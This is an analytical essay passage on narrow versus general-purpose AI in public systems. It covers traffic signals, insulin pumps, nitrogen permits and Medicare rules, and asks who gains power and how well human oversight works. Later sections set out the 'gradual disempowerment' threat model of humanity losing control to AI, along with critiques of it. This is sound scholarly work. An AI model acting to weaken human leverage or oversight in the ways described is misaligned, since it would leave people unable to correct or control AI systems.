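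Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) explain in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that evaluators of a task-specific system know what it is supposed to do, can test it on the inputs it will receive, and can repeat one another's tests. All of this is much harder with general-purpose models. These models also raise new legal problems, including copyright and defamation, and divide responsibility among the companies that build, adapt and deploy them.

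They nevertheless advise regulators to base most rules on uses and consequences rather than technical features. European law on genetically modified crops targeted one technique, so seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which may be as risky or riskier. A law that required "narrow AI" at junctions could similarly lead suppliers to redesign their products to fit the definition without making them safer.

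Basing the rules on how a program is used conflicts somewhat with Relins and Birks, who want the rules to distinguish between types of model. The two approaches can be combined if the use determines how much evidence of safety a regulator demands and the type of model determines which tests can provide it. Any program that sets a child's insulin dose should meet the same standard, but meeting it would probably be much harder for a general-purpose model.

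### Four meanings of "required"

People who disagree about whether a system requires general-purpose AI may be using the word in different ways.

| Required to... | Test | Answer from the cases |
|---|---|---|
| Operate | Does the ordinary job stop without the model? | No, wherever a narrow system already does the job |
| Handle exceptions | Do unlisted events do more harm without it? | Possibly at junctions, though people can handle many of them |
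| Design and maintain | Would people struggle to build or update the system without it? | Not so far, though it may save a lot of work |
| Compete | Do those who refuse the model lose out to those who use it? | Little evidence |

A system can be developed with general-purpose AI and then run without it. In both *SignalClaw* and *EvoSignal*, a language model writes a program, a simulator tests it, and the model revises it using a report on queues and delays. After many rounds, the developers keep a good program, which runs without the language model. Lei and colleagues let the code use only five traffic measurements and simple operations, so an engineer can read it. One of the *EvoSignal* programs worked well in four further scenarios without changes. Wang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *EvolveSignal*, used a similar method for fixed-time signals, which don't need detectors.

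A general-purpose model wrote the code for these programs, but a city could run any of them without one. All three projects relied on simulations, and their results don't show that only a language model could have written such programs. Engineers devised max-pressure signal control by hand, and patients wrote their own insulin software. In ordinary traffic, Lei and colleagues' programs performed 3 to 10 per cent worse than the best method in each scenario.

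The city could still depend on a language model for maintenance. If a new tram line opens, for example, an engineer might be able to edit the signal program's rules without the model. But if the code has become so complicated that only a language model can revise it safely, the city will need one for every major change, even though the lights run without it every day.

Competition may also push companies to use general-purpose AI to design their products before it pushes them to use it in operation. If general-purpose models helped one pump manufacturer develop and test better algorithms in half the time, its rivals might have to use such models too, even if the algorithms running the pumps stayed as narrow as they are now.

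## Who gained and lost power in the cases

A city that ran its lights, permits and pollution fines without any general-purpose model could still end up with different people in charge. A landlord who locks the thermostat gains power over the tenant, but the thermostat gains none. A machine would gain power only if it began to set its own targets, or if nobody could in practice change what it did.

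The table applies the four questions about power to the main systems in the seven cases.

| System | Who sets the target? | Who can override? | Who sees the data? | Who must obey? | Main shift in power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signals retimed on Google's advice | The city, though Google chose to minimise stops | City engineers | Google, and the city for its own counts | Everyone at the junction | Some to Google, through its data |
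| Greenhouse software | The grower | The grower | The grower and the platform | Nobody else | Little so far |
| Tractor software | John Deere, for engine limits | Deere and its dealers, before the settlement | Deere, and the farmer in part | The farmer | From farmers to Deere |
| Dutch nitrogen calculator | Parliament and ministers, within EU law | The courts | Anyone can read the code | Farmers, builders and the state | From permit officers to modellers and courts |
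| Surat's emissions market | The state regulator | The regulator | The regulator and the market operator | The plants | From inspectors to fixed rules |
| China's city monitors | The central government | The central government | The central government and the public | Local governments | From local officials to the centre and residents |
| Delhi's pollution stages | The commission | The commission | The public | Drivers, builders and schools | Little because of software |
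| Insulin pump | The wearer, within the maker's limits | The wearer | The wearer, often the clinic and the maker | Nobody else | Mostly to the wearer |
| Heart alert on a watch | The manufacturer | The wearer | The wearer | Nobody | To the wearer |
| Breathing machine | The insurer | The insurer, sometimes after an appeal | The maker, supplier, clinic and insurer | The patient | From patients to insurers |

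None of these systems took power for itself. Two came closest: the insulin pump, which doses a sleeping person without the wearer's approval, and Surat's rule for missing readings, which charged closed factories for dust they hadn't emitted. The wearer can switch the pump to manual control in the morning, and the regulator corrected the factories' accounts. The language model in one Chinese city adjusts lights under supervision. But a program with one bounded task has little room to develop aims of its own, so a set of mostly narrow systems was unlikely to include a machine taking over.

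In most of the cases, power moved from some people to others. Deere gained power over farmers, insurers gained power over patients who use breathing machines, and local officials in Chinese cities lost some power to residents. Asking only whether people keep power would miss these shifts, because people held it both before and after.

### Discretion moves to the designers

Dutch officials who awarded student grants once had great freedom. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how officials could give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One department head saw a student arrive by car and decided he could pay for his own education. From the mid-1960s, computers gradually took over the work, until officials did little more than press a button to accept the computer's proposal. After a new law in 1986, the computer decided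 alone, and a person looked at an application only if the student objected.

Speeding fines changed faster. Until 1990, a police officer could let a driver off with a warning, a prosecutor could lower the fine, and a judge could hear the driver's reasons. Then cameras began to photograph number plates, and a central agency sent out fixed fines without anyone looking at the case. The new law ended reductions for drivers who could show that a road sign was missing. At first, the penalty notice didn't give the agency's telephone number.

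Bovens and Zouridis call the result a system-level bureaucracy. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) later used the term for organisations that once employed large numbers of front-line officials and now use data science to plan where to intervene. Discretion in such an organisation has moved to the designers and legal staff who decide how the program applies a vague word in the law. The designers of the student grant system, for example, interpreted the rules on travel costs in a way that a court later rejected.

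One benefit of the change is that decisions no longer depend on whether an official sees someone arrive by car. Bovens and Zouridis also cite research in which decisions became more lawful when software fully supported them. They see new dangers in designers making policy without answering to parliament and in programs failing to account for circumstances a person would have noticed.

Scale makes the designers' choices matter more. Suppose 500 officials each decide 1,000 applications a year. If one official misreads a rule and wrongly refuses a tenth of his cases, 100 people are refused, and some may succeed if they apply again and get a colleague. If a program that handles all 500,000 applications contains the same mistake, it wrongly refuses 50,000 people, and applying again produces the same answer. But the program is easier to fix, because one correction helps everybody.

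The nitrogen calculator fits this account well. A provincial officer has almost no say over whether a barn exceeds the limit of 0.005 moles, while modellers can change the result for many farms at once by revising an emission factor. The account fits less well above the limit, where officers still judge a full assessment and the courts make the final decision.

Bovens and Zouridis want such software to have supervision by parliament or an audit office, hardship clauses for unusual cases, and publicly accessible decision rules. AERIUS is already more open to the public than most government software, since anyone can run it and read its code. Many farmers are still angry, because understanding the calculation doesn't help a farmer who gets a result of 0.0051 and needs 0.0049.

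### Danaher on decisions that nobody can follow

A farmer can at least inspect the nitrogen model. Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, is concerned with systems that the people affected can't understand at all. By algocracy he means government in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part in public decisions. He doesn't mean computers seizing control. He also separates this problem, which he calls opacity, from the more familiar worry that companies and states collect data in secret. His argument has two premises:

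1. A public decision procedure is legitimate only if people can take part in it and understand it.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms leaves less room for both.

Danaher argues that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy, even if the results are excellent. In his view, people subject to a program that flags likely tax evaders need more than a rough explanation of what it does, because they must be able to examine and dispute the factors it uses.

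Danaher gives the example of an Amazon warehouse where software assigns each item to wherever there is space, so books may sit beside kitchen equipment. The method wastes less room, but workers can't find anything without the software's directions. Danaher thinks public decisions could come to depend on software in the same way, and he doubts that anyone can easily prevent it. Companies and agencies keep their code secret, programs that learn from data often produce results without an explanation, and each new program runs on top of others that different teams wrote.

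Traffic signals give his argument only partial support. The max-pressure rule consists of two short formulas, so a patient resident could follow it, but a controller trained by reinforcement learning has no rule that anyone can read. City engineers see Green Light's suggestions but not the closed models behind them. Residents had no part in signal timing when engineers wrote the plans by hand, so they have lost little power. They are excluded mostly because nobody asks them. A council could change that by publishing the weights it gives to buses, cars and pedestrians and then voting on them.

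When cameras replaced police officers, Dutch drivers lost someone who would at least listen to them. But a fixed fine for driving 15 kilometres an hour too fast is easy to understand. People can lose their say in a decision even when they understand it, so clearer algorithms would solve only part of the problem.

Danaher doesn't conclude that governments should remove the software. Algorithms can find tax evaders whom an understaffed agency would miss. They may also treat minorities more fairly than prejudiced officials do, although programmers can build the same prejudice into the code. He sees a trade-off between better results and participation, and is pessimistic about avoiding it.

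### Yeung's three parts of regulation

In a 2018 article on algorithmic regulation, Karen Yeung, a British-based legal scholar, divides any regulatory system into three parts: setting a standard, gathering information and changing behaviour. Her division can be used to identify which part of a regulator's work software has taken over. Software can apply a fixed standard or adapt it, report what has happened or predict what will happen, and impose a sanction itself or recommend one to a person. Together, these three pairs of options give eight types of system.

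In Surat's market, the regulator sets the cap, monitors record past emissions, and penalties are nearly automatic. Faulty data collection produced false estimates for closed plants, which would have led to fines if the regulator hadn't stepped in. Delhi relies more on prediction, but a committee decides whether to order a ban, so a bad forecast doesn't automatically lead to one.

Yeung's types are useful for finding the point at which a person should check the result. They don't show who gains from the system, because a regulator, a landlord and a monopolist could all use a fixed standard, live monitoring and automatic penalties.

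### Regulating by outcomes

In 2013 the American technology publisher Tim O'Reilly made the best-known case for algorithmic regulation. He argued that laws should state goals, rights and limits, while the detailed rules should change as often as a programmer updates code. He listed four requirements: a deep understanding of the outcome people want, real-time measurement of it, rules that adjust to new data, and a periodic check that the rules work, so that a twenty-year-old policy doesn't survive merely because nobody has reviewed it.

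Evgeny Morozov, a critic of the technology industry, replied in 2014 that this approach hides political disagreements. People who agree on a goal such as better health still disagree about how to reach it and who should pay. Measuring and correcting effects can also draw attention away from their causes, especially when correcting an individual's behaviour is cheaper than changing the conditions behind it.

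Medicare's rule for breathing machines is a good test of O'Reilly's approach because it regulates by a measured result, the hours of use each night. It is poor regulation by O'Reilly's own standard, because hours of use are only a proxy for better health. A serious check would find patients who wear the mask every night and don't get better.

Morozov's objection would remain even if Medicare measured health perfectly. The rule leaves patients to adapt to the mask and doesn't address why masks are uncomfortable or why the machine costs so much. Somebody also has to decide whether the patient or the treatment is at fault when a patient can't bear the mask. More data could inform that decision, but it is a judgement about what insurers owe their members.

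Measurement can also start a political argument. Chinese residents couldn't easily complain about pollution that their local government had left out of its reports. O'Reilly has the better case when officials are hiding a result that everyone cares about, and Morozov does when people disagree about which result matters.

### Whether a right to override is enough

A common response to worries about power is to keep a person in charge. Danaher borrows three terms from the debate on military robots. With a person *in* the loop, nothing happens until someone approves it, as with Green Light's suggestions. With a person *on* the loop, the machine acts but someone can intervene, as with an insulin pump. With a person *out of* the loop, the machine acts without oversight. Dutch speeding fines came close to this unless the driver appealed.

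Ben Green, an American researcher on government algorithms, doubts that human oversight protects people as much as lawmakers assume. In a 2022 review of 41 policies that call for human oversight of such algorithms, he found that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. He argued that the policies make faulty systems look acceptable and shift the blame to the people overseeing them. He would instead require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, show by experiment that its form of oversight works, and submit both the justification and the evidence to democratic review.

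Research on over-trust supports him. In an experiment published in 2023, 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from AI. The most experienced radiologists were right about 82 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 46 per cent when it was wrong. Beginners were right about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20 per cent when it was wrong. Bovens and Zouridis mention a similar result among civil servants, who made most of their errors when the software covered only part of a case and they relied on it too heavily.

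People can also lose the skill they need to override an algorithm. Doctors at four Polish clinics found precancerous growths in 28 per cent of colonoscopies before they began using AI. After they began using it in some colonoscopies, they found growths in 22 per cent of those they did without it. The result is a reasonable warning, although the study was observational, so differences between patients or a heavier workload could explain part of the drop.

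Checking every decision can even increase the number of mistakes. Suppose software decides 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer catches 20 of these mistakes but wrongly overturns 4 per cent of the 950 correct decisions, or 38. There are now 68 mistakes. Review reduces the total only if

*c* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*)

where *e* is the share of decisions that the software gets wrong, *c* is the share of those mistakes that the reviewer catches, and *f* is the share of correct decisions that the reviewer spoils. In this example, *f* would have to be below about 2 per cent.

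An appeal works better because people with a wrong decision have more reason to complain. If 100 people appeal and 30 of them received wrong decisions, the same reviewer corrects 12 of those and changes about 3 correct decisions to wrong ones. The other 20 people with wrong decisions get no help because they don't appeal, perhaps because they didn't know they could or couldn't afford to. An agency would need random checks to find them.

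Better software makes human oversight harder. Danaher describes teams of a person and a chess program in which top players could be at a disadvantage because they second-guessed the program too often. If the software is nearly always right, a sensible overseer will rarely intervene, and will have little practice when it matters. Danaher adds that reviewing a complex algorithm takes experts, so human review may give those experts power over everyone else. He also doubts that personal AI assistants, similar to the loyal ones Aguirre proposes, would help much, because users would probably end up deferring to them.

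### The gradual disempowerment argument

An override also loses value if the people who hold it no longer matter to the institution. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humanity could lose control in this way without any machine rebelling. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve human wishes fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will.
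2. People keep them in line partly through deliberate acts such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions can't function without human work and thought.
3. If AI does the work and the thinking, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where institutions already reward harmful results, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The damage spreads, for instance when companies that no longer need workers use their wealth to influence the law.
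6. In the end, people can't command resources or affect what happens, and might not even be able to secure what they need to live.

A government needs people to pay taxes, staff its offices and serve in its army, so it has reasons to educate them and listen to them even between elections. Workers receive about 60 per cent of US national income, and consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending, so companies need people both to make things and to buy them. States that live on oil revenue need their citizens less because they don't have to tax them much, and they tend to be less answerable to them.

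Kulveit and colleagues also explain why, if AI took most jobs, taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income might backfire. Citizens would depend on the state for money while the state no longer depended on them for taxes, so they would have less power to object if it cut the payments.

The argument is mainly about AI that can replace people in nearly all their roles. Kulveit and colleagues write that earlier technology either made people more productive or automated "specific narrow tasks", and workers then moved to more complex ones. By this reasoning, a traffic signal controller is more like a loom or a calculator than the AI they fear.

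Narrow systems can still reduce the need for people, especially in enforcement. Suppose a government needs 5,000 inspectors to enforce an unpopular rule. If a fifth of them refuse, the rule goes unenforced in many places. If cameras and 100 technicians can do the same job, the government needs only 100 willing people. This doesn't require general intelligence, as the Dutch speed cameras show. Kulveit and colleagues count officials' discretion among the things that tie a state to human values, and Bovens and Zouridis saw that discretion moving to designers. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) also note in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that fairly limited systems can be hard to control when they are deployed widely enough or connected to important decisions.

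The cases contain only weak signs that automation makes institutions need people less. Surat's regulator relies less on its inspectors' judgement than it did, but it still needs factory owners to run their plants and people to maintain the monitors. Greenhouses still need workers to pick the fruit. None of the systems replaced citizens as taxpayers, voters or customers. A society would have to automate far more before its government could ignore most of its people, and by then its narrow systems together might be nearly as general as the AI that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

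### Would people put up with it?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the loss of influence worse but leave out feedback that would slow it, and that they treat the public as onlookers. Workers have resisted new technology before. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and unions in the creative industries have gone on strike over AI.

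Jedlička also expects countries to take different paths, because early decisions are hard to reverse and because the United States, China and the European Union have very different institutions. He thinks even the expectation of powerful AI could provoke a "social singularity", a reaction strong enough to redirect AI's development. He therefore thinks a single slide towards worldwide disempowerment is unlikely.

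The cases include some examples of the slowing feedback that Jedlička finds missing. Dutch farmers blocked by a calculation took their tractors onto the roads and backed a new party. Patients tired of waiting built their own insulin systems. The US government and five states sued Deere, and critics in Delhi seem to have pushed the commission to act sooner.

But each group had some leverage. Farmers have tractors, votes and food to sell, while a patient with sleep apnoea who loses a breathing machine has much less to bargain with. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to reduce such leverage, and they suggest that governments could use it to predict and stop unrest. The success of past protests is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that future ones will work. Decisions that are hard to reverse could also make a loss of power last longer.

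Jedlička concedes that a failed revolt can strengthen those in power, and that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest interrupted them. He also warns that societies have become overconfident because they have corrected themselves so often, and that they might fail to do so with AI that is cleverer than they are. His critique gives good reason to doubt that disempowerment is the default outcome, but it doesn't show that the mechanism is wrong.

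### Delegation that people can take back

The best defence of narrow automation starts from the fact that it usually replaces another person's discretion. The student who arrived by car was subject to an official's mood. Software with a written target can be easier to inspect than that official, and a narrow program can't expand into other tasks unnoticed. If people can also see what it does and stop it, they may have more control than before. Parents who let an insulin pump manage insulin overnight still set its target, and they get to sleep.

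Sienicki and Sienicki similarly argue that delegation doesn't disempower people as long as they keep effective decision rights, can replace the system, and have institutions that can revise the arrangement.

| Condition | Where people had it | Where they lacked it | A simple test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working fallback | Insulin users who went back to controlling their own pumps in 2019 | Farmers whose tractors needed a dealer's software | Turn the system off for a day |
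| Open data | Anyone who wants to check AERIUS | Cities that rely on Google's driving data | Ask an outsider to reproduce a result |
| Appeal | Surat's plants after the lockdown | Pedestrians facing a longer red light | Measure how long a wrong decision lasts |
| A choice of supplier | Boston, which also uses INRIX | Pump owners who can't change the algorithm | Get a price and a date for switching |

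A fallback is dependable only if it is in regular use. Boston's staff still adjust signals themselves, so they could probably manage without Google's advice. If a city had stopped counting its own traffic and needed a year to collect new counts, ending the contract on 60 days' notice would leave it without good data for about ten months.

Open data has to cover the people a system makes worse off, such as pedestrians at a retimed junction. An appeal has to reach someone who can change the rule as well as the single decision, or thousands of people will each have to win the same appeal. Two suppliers are a real choice only if they don't depend on the same data or underlying model.

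Each condition also has little effect without the others. Dutch farmers can check the calculation but can't choose another one. A pump owner can switch to manual control but can't see why the algorithm gave a particular dose. Deere's customers could in principle have bought another make of tractor, but not in the middle of a harvest.

These conditions protect whoever delegates a decision to an algorithm, but the person who has to obey it is often someone else. An insulin pump user is both, which largely explains why the pump compares so well with the other cases. Boston can stop taking Google's advice at any time, but someone waiting to cross Atlantic Avenue can't. The state, rather than the farmer, chose to use AERIUS to judge barn B, which is just above the nitrogen limit. The state can change the limit or replace the model, while the farmer can appeal, vote or build a smaller barn.
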